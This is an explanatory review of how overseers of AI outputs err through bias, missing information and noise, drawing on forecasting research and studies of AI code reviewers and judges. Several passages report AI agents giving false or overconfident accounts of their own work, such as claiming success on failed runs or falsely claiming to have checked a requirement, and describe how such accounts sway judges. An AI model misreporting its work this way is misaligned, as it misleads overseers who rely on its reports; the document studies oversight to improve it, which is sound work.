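# Bias, Missing Information and Noise in the Oversight of AI: Which Protocols Reduce Which Errors

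## What kinds of error does an overseer make?

In AI research, an overseer (or judge) is the person or AI model whose verdict determines whether an AI system's output is accepted, rejected or rewarded. During training, developers reward the system for outputs the overseer approves, which makes it more likely to produce similar ones. During testing, developers combine the verdicts into a score. The overseer also decides whether a system can be released or whether AI-written code can enter a product.

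The overseer is often a model too, mostly because there is too much for people to check. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that operate a computer through its screen. People spent roughly 800 hours labelling 1,019 records of such agents at work, and training a judge requires about a hundred times as many labels. In software, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes review as the new bottleneck, because coding agents write code faster than people can read it. A common response is to have a second model review each change.

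Reviewers struggle with the difficulty of the work as well as its volume. They can check a sum by redoing it, but they have to judge a proof some other way if they could not have written it. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined the term as making good use of limited human supervision. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues used it to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which gives both definitions, reports that there is no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using a scalable-oversight protocol in production. An oversight protocol is the fixed procedure an overseer follows to reach a verdict, such as a debate or a panel vote.

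The evidence on these protocols therefore comes mostly from experiments in which the researchers already know the correct answer, called the ground truth, and score the overseer against it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) imitated the gap in knowledge by having weaker language models judge stronger ones. On some tasks, they also didn't let the judge see the article that contained the answer.

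### One code review, three kinds of error

A developer who reviews code from an AI agent can make three kinds of error. She may be biased, and approve changes too readily. She may be missing information, because nobody has shown her a test that the code fails. Her judgment may also be noisy, so that she approves a change on Monday that she would have sent back on Friday.

Her readiness to approve is bias, meaning error in a predictable direction. Someone who knew her record could correct for it without opening the code. The unseen test is missing information, the gap between the relevant evidence she uses and the evidence that would settle the question. The difference between her Monday and Friday verdicts is noise, meaning variation unrelated to the right answer. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) drew this three-way split in *Bias, Information, Noise* for people who forecast political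 events, and their statistical model of it is called the BIN model.

Bias, missing information and noise can each lead an overseer to accept a wrong output (a false approval) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). Researchers usually report the false approval rate as a share of all wrong outputs and the false rejection rate as a share of all correct ones.

Shen and colleagues measured both rates in a situation close to the developer's. Three Claude 5.5 models from Anthropic (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), each at three effort settings, reviewed the same 90 AI-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. Every change had passed the tests of a public benchmark, but 55 were wrong, nearly all because they failed stronger tests that the reviewers could not see. The reviewers could read the code and write and run their own tests. Depending on model and effort, they approved between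 45% and 78% of the wrong changes and refused between 6% and 20% of the correct ones. Opus at high effort reviewed 20 changes a second time and reversed none of its verdicts, though with so few repeats the true reversal rate could be as high as 16%.

Two of the three authors work for a company that makes such review software. For 32 of the 55 changes labeled wrong, an AI coder judged that the original request does not require what the hidden test checks, so some of the false approvals may be sound decisions.

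A high rate of false approvals does not by itself prove bias. Opus at high effort approved 58 of the 90 changes when only 35 were correct, but the researchers had deliberately included a disproportionate number of wrong changes in the sample. By their count, only about one in six Django changes that pass the benchmark is wrong. With that mix, the same error rates would have Opus approve 86% of changes when 83% are correct, a bias of three percentage points toward approval. Most of the remaining error would be due to missing information, because the reviewer approves wrong changes when nothing it looked at shows they are wrong. This is an inference from the published counts, since the study did not separate bias, missing information and noise.

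The same caution applies to a study with "bias" in its title. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 AI models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would be right 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that approved everything. The judges did consistently overrate the feedback, but where wrong outputs are rare, a judge that cannot spot them will have a low catch rate even with almost no bias.

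Stricter judges also reject more valid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but recognised only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Out of a thousand pieces of feedback with the same mix of valid and invalid, it would catch about 40 invalid pieces and reject about 150 valid ones.

Sun and colleagues' data provide better evidence of a real bias toward acceptance. Across 27 AI judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, while failed runs outnumbered successful ones only by about four to three. The judges relied far more on the agent's written account of its work than on the screenshots. Removing that account changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge saw changed 5–7%. So a failed run that ended with a confident claim of success tended to pass. This is also a case of missing information, because evidence that an overseer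 has but doesn't use can't inform its verdict. People have a similar weakness, called automation bias. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how developers may accept detailed, authoritative-looking AI text without checking it.

Noise is easier to isolate, at least in principle, because a researcher can ask the same overseer the same question twice. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen had seven experienced software professionals estimate how many hours six programming tasks would take, then estimate the same tasks again, among dozens of others, a month or more later. The higher estimate exceeded the lower by 71% on average. One professional estimated 80 hours for a task the first time and 30 the second. The professionals were estimating effort rather than judging correctness, but their inconsistency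 is the kind of noise that matters in oversight.

AI judges vary widely in how often they change their verdicts when re-run. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models compared pairs of answers on 29 tasks, and about one verdict in seven changed. Sun and colleagues found that 6–9% of verdicts changed. Verdicts were steadier in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether agents had admitted to unfinished work. A single verdict matched the majority of eight repeats 97.7% of the time. The tasks and settings differ too much for these figures to rank the judges. The noise matters less in a test score, where random reversals largely cancel when averaged over many cases, than in training, where each verdict becomes a separate reward.

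A judge can be consistent and still be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges and found two that almost always repeated their own verdicts but were swayed by the order of the answers. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge unaffected by order would choose each position half the time. One of the two, Qwen 3 8B, chose one position about 69% of the time.

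### What the classical formula leaves out

Statistics has an older split with only two parts. If an overseer judges the same thing many times, then

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Here the bias is the average judgment minus the true value, and the variance is the average squared distance of the judgments from their own mean. Suppose a piece of work deserves 60 points out of 100, and an overseer who forgets each earlier verdict gives it 62, 66, 70, 74 and 78. The mean is 70, so the bias is 10 and its square is 100. The scores lie 8, 4, 0, 4 and 8 points from their mean, so the variance is (64 + 16 + 0 + 16 + 64) / 5 = 32. The errors relative to the true value are 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18, and their squares average 132, which is the squared bias plus the variance. Averaging a great many such scores would remove the variance but not the bias.

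The formula works well for repeated measurements of one thing, but an overseer has to tell many things apart. Suppose an overseer sees a hundred answers, fifty of them right, and must estimate the probability that each one is right. If the overseer says "50%" every time, the estimates have no noise, because a second round would produce the same ones. They also have no overall bias, because their average equals the share of right answers. But they are useless for choosing which answers to keep.

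The loss shows up in the Brier score, the usual measure for stated probabilities. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong), averaged over questions, so lower is better. The overseer who always says 50% scores 0.25, compared with 0 for one who knows every answer.

The two-part formula does not explain that 0.25 well. Applied to one answer at a time, it counts the whole amount as squared bias, because the overseer is 0.5 too low on every right answer and 0.5 too high on every wrong one. Nobody can correct this bias without first knowing which answers are right. Pooled over the hundred answers, the errors cancel and the bias is zero, but the Brier score is still 0.25, which only a component for missing information can explain.

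Variance can also overstate noise, since an overseer's judgments may differ from case to case because of what the overseer has found out. In an example from Satopää and colleagues, a forecaster gives the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. A forecaster who hasn't seen either toss and is free of bias and noise says 25% in every round. One who learns the result of the first toss says 0% after tails and 50% after heads. These forecasts vary more, but none of the variation is noise, and the Brier score improves from 0.1875 to 0.125. Variation counts as noise only if it is unrelated to the outcome.

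### The protocols

Researchers have proposed several ways to help an overseer, and the simplest baseline for all of them is an overseer who answers alone.

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue against each other, or one criticises the other's answer, before a judge. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the hope behind debate as being that pointing out a flaw in a false claim is easier than directly verifying a true one. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question it before deciding.

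Decomposition means breaking a hard question into smaller ones, judging each separately and combining the results. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related method already used to train models to do mathematics, in which process reward models grade each step of a solution and not just its final answer. A panel consists of several overseers who vote, discuss the case or have their verdicts averaged.

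Tools such as a search engine, a place to run code or an AI assistant let the overseer gather evidence that the output does not contain. Overseer training happens before any judging and consists of instruction and practice with feedback for people, or further training on examples for models.

Recchia and colleagues point out that most studies of such protocols record only whether the final verdict was correct. A judge who rejects a flawed solution because of an imagined flaw then gets the same credit as one who found the real one, though there is less reason to trust the first judge on the next problem.

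### When the remedy misses the error

Majority voting does little to correct errors that judges share. Sun and colleagues let their three best AI judges vote, and accuracy rose by about one point over the best single judge at several times the price. The judges tended to fail on the same hard cases, so the extra votes mostly repeated the same mistakes. Jain and colleagues found that a majority of their 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four judges veto an item, which requires more agreement for approval than a majority vote does, raised that to 30.9%, and 95.5% of the valid feedback still got through.

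Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives the same effect in a theoretical model. Twelve judges with similar training, whose biases correlate at 0.9, remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, while their noise falls to 0.29 of a single judge's. The panel's verdicts are therefore more consistent but almost as biased as one judge's, which is arguably worse than relying on one judge whom everyone knows to be fallible.

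The wrong remedy can also do direct harm. When Shen and colleagues raised Haiku, the smallest of their reviewers, from low to medium effort, the mean cost per review rose by about 60%. Haiku caught eight more of the 55 wrong changes but also refused five more of the 35 correct ones. The average of its two success rates (wrong changes caught, correct changes passed) barely moved, from 58.1% to 58.2%. Haiku had apparently become stricter without getting better at telling good code from bad. Among a thousand changes with Django's usual mix of good and bad, the move to medium effort would stop about 24 more bad ones and hold up about 119 more good ones. The counts behind these estimates are small, and three of the medium-effort reviews counted as refusals only because they contained no usable verdict. At high effort, Haiku caught seven more wrong changes than at medium and refused three fewer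 correct ones. A change in strictness alone would move both counts in the same direction, so this result requires better use of the evidence or less noise.

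## How did forecasting researchers separate the three, and what did they find?

Error counts can show that a code reviewer has become stricter, but they don't show how much of its error is bias, missing information or noise. Forecasting researchers had better data for separating the three. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, sponsored a tournament in which thousands of people gave probabilities for hundreds of world events. One competing research team, the Good Judgment Project, gave training or teammates to some randomly chosen forecasters. Those forecasters became more accurate, and Satopää and colleagues built the BIN model to find out which errors had shrunk.

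### The coin game with bias and noise

In the coin game described earlier, a forecaster who sees the first of the two tosses puts the chance of two heads at 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Her average forecast is 25%, which is also how often two heads come up.

Now suppose she wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. She still says 0% after tails, but she says 60% after heads, so her average forecast rises to 30%. This error is bias, and here it raises her Brier score only slightly, from 0.125 to 0.13.

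Noise raises her Brier score far more. Suppose the researcher tells her the results of two tosses, only one of which counts toward the outcome, and she believes that both do. She forecasts 100% after two heads and 0% after anything else. Her average forecast is again 25%, so she has no bias, and she has the same relevant information as before. But her Brier score doubles to 0.25, which is worse than the 0.1875 of someone who sees no tosses and always forecasts 25%.

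Satopää and colleagues tell noise from information by comparing the variance of the forecasts to their covariance with the outcomes. The covariance measures how far forecasts and outcomes move together (the average product of their deviations from their means). For the forecaster who saw one relevant toss, both quantities equal 0.0625, so all the variation in her forecasts reflects information. For the forecaster misled by the irrelevant toss, the covariance is still 0.0625 but the variance is 0.1875, and the difference of 0.125 is noise.

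### The formulas

For real events, the BIN model replaces the coin tosses with a large number of signals, past and future, that count for or against the event. Their sum is Z*, and the event happens if Z* is above 0. Satopää and colleagues assume Z* follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and set its mean so that the event's probability equals the base rate, which is how often such events happen.

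A forecaster picks up some of these signals, misses others and lets in some that are irrelevant. The result is her reading of the situation, Z0, which also follows a normal distribution. Her bias is the mean of her readings minus the mean of Z*:

μ0 = E[Z0] − E[Z*]

Her information is the covariance of her readings with Z*, which shows how closely they follow what will decide the event:

γ0 = Cov(Z0, Z*)

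Her noise is the rest of the variance in her readings:

δ0 = Var(Z0) − γ0

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means knowing everything that will decide the event. Some of the signals have not happened yet, so missing information here includes facts that nobody could have known. Noise has no upper limit.

The forecaster then reports the probability

p = Φ(Z0 / √(1 − γ0))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The divisor allows for what she doesn't know. The less information she has, the larger it is, and the closer a given reading brings her to 50%.

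Suppose her information is 0.36, which makes the divisor 0.8. If her reading is −0.4, she reports Φ(−0.5), or 31%. A bias of +0.4 would raise the reading to 0 and the report to 50%, and it would also raise both on every other question. Irrelevant news might lower the reading from −0.4 to −0.8 and the report to 16%, but it could just as easily raise both on the next question.

Unlike older models, this one treats information as separate from bias and noise. *Partial Information Framework* (2015), a forerunner, divided a forecast's distance from the truth into only bias and noise, and dealt with how to combine forecasts already corrected for bias.

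### Why forecasters must be unaware of their errors

The reporting formula assumes that the forecaster doesn't know about her own bias and noise. Without this assumption, nobody could work out the components from her forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster has information of 0.4 and noise of 0.4, and knows that half the variance in her readings is noise. She would discount her readings accordingly, and her reports would then follow the same distribution as those of a noise-free forecaster with information of γ0² / (γ0 + δ0) = 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2. A researcher who sees only the reports therefore can't tell a well-informed forecaster who corrects for her noise from a less informed one who has none.

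Satopää and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that the forecasters knew the tournament used Brier scores. These scores reward honest probabilities, so the forecasters had good reason to correct the errors they knew about. The estimates therefore cover only the bias and noise that remained after these corrections.

To keep the calculation manageable, the model also assumes that everyone in a group has the same expected bias, information and noise, and that the events are unrelated to each other. It therefore describes groups, not individuals. Separating the three requires many events, because a single forecast of 70% for something that didn't happen could be wrong for any of the three reasons. The researchers estimate the values for both groups in a comparison together, treating all values as equally likely at first and then updating on the forecasts and outcomes. In simulations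 with 100 questions, where they knew the true values, the typical error of the estimates was always below 0.14 and mostly well below 0.05.

### Dividing the credit for an improvement

After the model estimates the three components for an ordinary group and an improved one, the researchers want to know how much the change in each component contributed to the better Brier score. This is hard because the benefit of changing one component depends on the other two.

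Satopää and colleagues illustrate the problem with an event that happens half the time. One forecaster has no information and so much noise that she says 0% or 100% at random, which gives her a score of 0.5. Another has full information and no noise, and scores 0. If the first forecaster loses her noise first, she says 50% every time and her score falls to 0.25. Gaining full information then lowers it to 0. If she gains the information first, her score stays at 0.5 because the noise still makes her forecasts random. Removing the noise then lowers it to 0.

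So noise accounts for an improvement of 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the order. Neither order is the right one, so the researchers average the two results, which gives 0.375 for noise and 0.125 for information. With bias included, they average over six orders. These averages are called Shapley values, after a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, and they always add up to the total improvement.

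### What training, teams and selection changed

For the real data, Satopää and colleagues used yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011 (it didn't). They coded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, and about 19% of the outcomes were "yes". They used the forecasts that stood 30 days before the outcome. Each comparison covered 87 to 191 questions.

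The training was a tutorial on probability. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that it taught forecasters to ask how often similar things had happened before, average several opinions, use statistical models where these fit, and watch for biases such as overconfidence. Team members debated their forecasts online, but each submitted their own. Each year, the most accurate 2% of forecasters became "superforecasters" and worked together the following year.

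The table gives the actual Brier scores and the share of the comparison group's expected score that each component removed.

| Comparison | Brier score | Noise | Bias | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for individuals | 0.21 to 0.19 | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Training, for teams | 0.18 to 0.16 | 10.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Teams instead of individuals, untrained | 0.22 to 0.18 | 8.3% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
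| Teams instead of individuals, trained | 0.19 to 0.14 | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 0.14 to 0.08 | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Superforecasters instead of untrained individuals | 0.19 to 0.08 | 23.5% | 15.0% | 8.1% |

Noise fell the most in every comparison, which surprised the researchers. They had designed the training to correct biases, yet almost nine-tenths of its estimated benefit for individuals came from lower noise. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Secret Ingredients of Superforecasting*, a plain-language account of the results, describes all three measures, not just training, as attempts to reduce bias, of which only teaming succeeded. The model's estimated probability that teams had less bias than individuals was at least 99%, while the probability that training reduced bias was 77% to 86%. The superforecasters' estimated gains from lower bias are large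 but also uncertain, since the probability that they were less biased than trained teams was only 73%.

Untrained forecasters were heavily influenced by irrelevant information. In the comparison of trained and untrained individuals, the untrained had an estimated noise level of 0.91 and an information level of 0.34. They also expected too much change, with a bias of 0.46. Someone with that bias and no information would give every event a 33% chance, when only 19% of the events happened. Superforecasters had an information level of 0.60, a noise level of 0.28 and almost no bias.

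Satopää and colleagues suggest that training helped people turn vague hunches such as "a distinct possibility" into consistent numbers, and that team members avoided erratic forecasts because others could see them. They didn't test either explanation. Teams also reduced bias more when the outcome was far off, and gained more from information when it was closer and there was more news to share.

### Is noise really half the problem?

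The researchers also calculated how much the expected score would fall if forecasters became perfect on each component. For untrained individuals, they estimated that eliminating noise would cut the score by about 50%, eliminating bias by 33% and having perfect information by 16%.

The 50% figure overstates what removing noise alone could do, because it is a Shapley value, which averages the effect of removing noise over different orders of improvement, including those in which other improvements come first. With the published estimates for untrained individuals, the model's formula gives an expected Brier score of about 0.24. Removing only the noise lowers it to about 0.15, a 38% reduction.

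The 16% for information also understates how much information would help a group that has already dealt with its noise. Information gets a small share because it helps little while forecasts are very noisy. If untrained forecasters lost all their noise and bias, the formula would still give them a score of about 0.12, half of what they started with, and only more information could reduce it further.

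### Overconfidence counts as noise

Part of the result follows from how Satopää and colleagues define bias. They use the word only for forecasts that are too high or too low on average. An overconfident forecaster goes too high on some questions and too low on others, so they count overconfidence as noise. They also point out that random noise produces overconfidence by itself, because it pushes forecasts toward 0% and 100%. Most psychologists instead call overconfidence a bias, and Moore and colleagues suggest that it may be the most consequential one.

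But people can be overconfident without being erratic. Suppose a forecaster predicts events that happen half the time, and her evidence always justifies a forecast of either 30% or 70%. She says 10% whenever it justifies 30%, and 90% whenever it justifies 70%. Her forecasts are right on average, and she would give the same ones if asked again. Yet their variance is 0.16 and their covariance with the outcomes is 0.08, so by the arithmetic of the coin game half of the variance is noise.

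This matters for the training result because the same tutorial reduced overconfidence. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people in the same tournament and found that about an hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year. Overconfidence was only about 3% to begin with, and training and teamwork together reduced it to 1%. Some of the noise reduction measured with BIN may therefore be the correction of a bias in the ordinary sense, as the training's designers intended, though nobody has published an estimate of how much.

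Lasting differences between people cause a similar difficulty. If one member of a group always expects too much change and another always expects too little, their errors cancel in the group's average and the group shows no bias. Because the model assigns everyone in a group the same expected bias, it counts the difference between these two people as noise, even though each person's error is predictable.

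### Could noise be a sign that the model fits badly?

In the BIN model, noise is the variation that remains after accounting for information, so if the model describes forecasters badly, some of the mismatch can end up in the noise estimate. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that training could appear to reduce noise merely because the model fits trained forecasters better than untrained ones.

There is some sign that the model fits poorly. Untrained individuals had an expected score of 0.24 but actually scored 0.21, and superforecasters had an expected score of about 0.13 but actually scored 0.08. Overestimating noise would produce gaps in this direction, but so would underestimating information.

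Critics in Commoncog's *Reduce Noise, Not Cognitive Biases*, an online discussion of the paper, object that the researchers assume their model is correct and then use it to deduce quantities they can't observe. They also complain that the researchers used old tournament data, and ask for a prediction that an experiment could check.

The paper reports a small experiment that varied information, noise and bias separately. People predicted the moves of computer players in a repeated game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Some people saw about twice as many earlier rounds, which gave them more information. For others, the researchers altered a few of the moves they saw. In one condition, the changes could turn cooperation into defection or the reverse, which should add noise. In another, they only turned cooperation into defection, which should add bias. The model's estimates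 reflected these manipulations. The researchers also simulated data that broke the model's assumptions about normal distributions and unrelated events, and the model still recovered the true values reasonably well.

These checks make it unlikely that the noise finding comes purely from the method. They don't establish the exact size of the noise effect in the tournament, so the ranking of noise above bias and information is more reliable than the percentages.

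The comparisons with superforecasters also don't show that putting people in an elite team would make them less noisy. The researchers assigned training and teams at random, so the differences in those comparisons are effects of the treatment. But they chose superforecasters for their record of low Brier scores, which erratic forecasters rarely build up, so superforecasters' low noise is partly a result of that selection.

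About ten days before the outcome, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams because they underestimated the chance of late surprises. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were trying to win. Someone who moves a forecast from 5% to 0.5% gains a little nearly every time and loses heavily only when the event happens.

### Averages and markets

An easier way to reduce noise is to combine forecasts people have already made. *Decomposing the effects of crowd-wisdom aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2023) applied the BIN model to several ways of doing this, again with the tournament data.

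Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging untrained individuals' probabilities improved the Brier score by 0.07 through lower noise but worsened it by 0.02 through more bias and lost information.

The added bias comes from the limits of the probability scale. When the true chance is low, noise can push a forecast up a long way but down only as far as 0%, so the average ends up too close to 50%. The remedy is to average the forecasts on the probit scale, the unlimited scale used for the BIN model's readings, and then convert the result back to a probability. For example, forecasts of 2.3%, 16% and 50% have a plain average of 23%. On the probit scale they are −2, −1 and 0, which average −1, or 16%. In the tournament data, probit averaging removed noise and left bias and information roughly unchanged.

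Averaging forecasts cannot combine what different people know. In the coin game, suppose one forecaster sees that the first toss landed heads and another sees that the second did. Each correctly says 50%, so their average is also 50%, although between them they know that the answer is 100%. Averaging treats disagreement as noise, and it doesn't account for the different reasons that two people who agree may have.

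Satopää and colleagues tested two methods meant to do better. One is a Bayesian aggregator, which uses the amount of disagreement among forecasters to estimate how much of it is noise. It treats some of the remaining disagreement as separate information and usually moves the combined forecast further from 50%, because several people with independent evidence justify more confidence than any one of them. The other is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. They found that both methods improved all three components. Markets improved information the most and gave the largest overall gain of any method that needed no record of past performance, although the data came from one year and only two markets.

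The Bayesian method reduced bias partly because of the questions used. People expected too much change, so their individual forecasts were too close to 50%, and moving the combined forecast away from 50% happened to correct this. It would not have done so if "yes" and "no" had been equally common answers.

The more complex methods can also treat noise as information. When forecasters had already shared what they knew in teams, their remaining disagreements were mostly noise, and the Bayesian aggregator did worse than the probit average. For superforecasters, the differences between the methods were small and not statistically significant, so a simple average worked about as well as the others. The right method for a group, including a panel of overseers, therefore depends on why its members disagree.

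### AI forecasters

The BIN model needs only probabilities and outcomes, so it also works for AI systems. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used it in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* to study how training changes a language model's forecasts. Satopää and Tetlock, two of the BIN model's creators, are co-authors.

The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on about 7,000 questions drawn from the news, each with articles from before a cutoff date. The model produced eight forecasts for each question. The researchers scored these against the real outcome, and the training made forecasts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. They repeated the process with five scoring rules, all of which reward honest probabilities, and tested the resulting models on 965 new questions with five forecasts each.

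Training lowered the Brier score from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173. Unlike with people, the improvement came mainly from lower bias, which reduced the untrained model's expected score by 3.7% to 6.6%. Better information reduced it by 1.3% to 3.7%. The effect of noise ranged from a 2.6% reduction to a 1.6% increase, and under two of the rules the trained models were slightly noisier than the untrained one.

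Two differences may help explain the contrast with human training. First, the people took a short course, whereas the model received feedback on thousands of outcomes, of which only 27% were "yes". Feedback like this is a good way to learn how often things happen, and after training the model gave low probabilities far more often. The test questions had nearly the same share of "yes" answers, at 28.5%, so the correction might help less on questions with a different mix. Second, the human noise figures include disagreements between people, while the AI figures come from one model answering repeatedly.

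Two models with nearly the same accuracy can still make different errors. Turtel and colleagues trained one model with the Brier score and another with a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The models scored 0.1648 and 0.1653, but the first had gained more information and the second had a larger reduction in noise. When the researchers repeated both runs with three different random starting points, the small difference in accuracy changed direction, while the difference in information and noise remained.

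They suggest that a noisy forecaster with little bias is a good choice when someone can average its repeated answers, and that a steadier one is a good choice when people act on a single forecast. Taking the median of the untrained model's five answers to each question lowered its Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, about a third of the improvement from the best training.

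## How can the split be measured in someone who judges AI outputs?

To apply the BIN model to an overseer, a researcher treats "this output is correct" as the event. The overseer states the probability that the output is correct and approves it if that probability is above 50%. A positive bias is then a bias towards approval.

Unlike forecasting, where some of what decides the event hasn't happened yet, oversight concerns facts that are already settled, such as whether a program has a bug. An overseer's information could therefore in principle reach 1, although finding the missing evidence may take a long calculation or a document the overseer can't open.

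No published study appears to have applied the BIN model to an oversight protocol. The closest work, by Turtel and colleagues, used language models to forecast news events, not to judge another system's outputs. The evidence on overseers comes from experiments that each measure one or two of the components.

### A worked example

Suppose half of an AI system's outputs are correct, and an overseer has a bias of 0.5, information of 0.3 and noise of 0.9, which are close to the values for the untrained forecasters in the tournament. The BIN formulas of Satopää and colleagues then give the error rates in the top row of the table. The other rows show the error rates when one or two components improve.

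| Overseer | Verdicts that are right | Wrong outputs approved | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 58% | 60% | 24% |
| Bias removed | 59% | 41% | 41% |
| Noise removed | 62% | 70% | 7% |
| Information doubled | 65% | 51% | 19% |
| Bias and noise removed | 68% | 32% | 32% |

Removing the bias barely changes her accuracy, because she swaps false approvals for almost as many false rejections. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how much the bias matters, which would be a great deal if each false approval put a security hole into a product.

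Removing the noise makes her more accurate, but she also approves more of the wrong outputs. The noise sometimes pushed her reading of a wrong output below 0, so she rejected it by luck. Without the noise, her readings stay closer to their average, which the bias has placed above 0, and she approves 82% of everything she sees instead of 68%. Reducing noise can therefore increase the effect of a bias. Correcting the bias also improves her accuracy more once the noise is gone, by six or seven points instead of about one.

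Error rates alone can't show which components produced them. An overseer with no noise, a bias of 0.125 and information of only 0.075 would have the same error rates as the noisy overseer in the top row, so counts of approvals and rejections wouldn't distinguish the two. They need different remedies, though, because the noisy overseer needs steadier judgment and the noise-free one needs more evidence.

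But their stated probabilities would differ. About two-thirds of the noisy overseer's would lie between 24% and 97%, compared with 44% to 66% for the other overseer's. A study that records only verdicts misses this difference, so it needs another experiment to tell noise from missing information.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists have long used a two-part split called signal detection theory. It describes an overseer by her sensitivity, which is how well she tells wrong outputs from correct ones, and her threshold (or criterion), which is how much suspicion she needs before she rejects something. The usual measure of sensitivity is

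d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of correct outputs rejected)

where z turns a share into the point on a standard normal curve that has that share below it. An overseer who rejects both kinds equally often has a d′ of 0.

For the overseer in the example, d′ is about 0.45. Removing her bias doesn't change it, while removing her noise raises it to 0.98 and doubling her information raises it to 0.84. So d′ separates bias from the other two components but doesn't distinguish between noise and missing information. The threshold depends on more than bias too, because it is measured relative to the spread of the overseer's impressions. Removing her noise while keeping her bias at 0.5 would more than double her threshold's measured distance from neutral.

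The formula also assumes that impressions of wrong outputs vary as much as impressions of correct ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version for cases where they don't. This version uses the judge's confidence ratings, because each level of confidence works like a separate threshold and gives the researcher more points to fit.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used signal detection theory in *Beyond Accuracy* to test the common worry that a system can fool an AI overseer by describing its own work as thorough. Five AI models judged restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one. The overseers always saw the customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied the recommending system's account of its own checks, from no account to a detailed one in which the system falsely claimed, when its recommendation was wrong,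 to have verified the broken requirement.

The overseers caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations in every condition. But they rejected 39% of the correct ones without an account and 60% with a detailed one, so their accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Because d′ didn't fall (it went from 2.42 to 2.68), the researchers attribute the whole loss to a stricter threshold.

The rise in false rejections is clear, but the evidence that sensitivity held steady is weaker. When an overseer catches nearly every error, d′ depends heavily on a few verdicts. Each estimate is based on 285 verdicts on wrong recommendations, and a single miss would have lowered the final one from 2.68 to about 2.3.

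Missing information also explained part of the apparent strictness. In the comparison above, the reviews weren't labeled with the restaurant they described. When Chen and colleagues added that label, false rejections after the most elaborate account fell from 96% to 65% for Qwen3, from 75% to 54% for MiniMax M2.5 and from 58% to 30% for Gemma 3. Even with labels, these three models rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts grew more detailed, and this remaining effect is more likely to be a real bias. The accounts had little effect on two Claude Opus models.

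A strict threshold can be the right choice. The researchers calculated that the extra false rejections would be justified if a missed error did about fifteen times as much harm as a false rejection. So before calling an overseer biased, a researcher has to tell her how harmful each kind of error is, or ask her for a probability and let someone else set the threshold.

### Changing one thing at a time

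The restaurant experiment worked because the researchers held the recommendation fixed and changed only what surrounded it. Other experiments isolate each component in the same way.

Researchers measure noise by repeating the question. *The Coin Flip Judge?* put each question to two models 50 times. On average, one verdict in seven changed, but the rate varied widely between questions. The verdict never changed on about a third of the questions, while on 28% it differed from the majority in more than a fifth of the runs. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time.

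Repeating a judgment can give a misleading measure of noise. In that study, the two answers appeared in random order each time, so some of the changes may reflect a preference for one position rather than noise. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning also reversed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested, which repeating one wording would not have shown. Norman and colleagues had to switch off caching because a stored reply would have looked like perfect consistency. People can remember their earlier answers, so Grimstad and Jørgensen left a month or more between estimates.

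A researcher can test for a particular bias by changing a feature that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges and found that swapping the order reversed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and 17% on JudgeBench, which is harder and has objectively correct answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure rose from 8% to 25%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were less sensitive to order on the harder questions. Measuring a judge's bias on easy questions may therefore reveal little about its bias on hard ones. Some of these reversals are noise, since a verdict can also change when the order stays the same.

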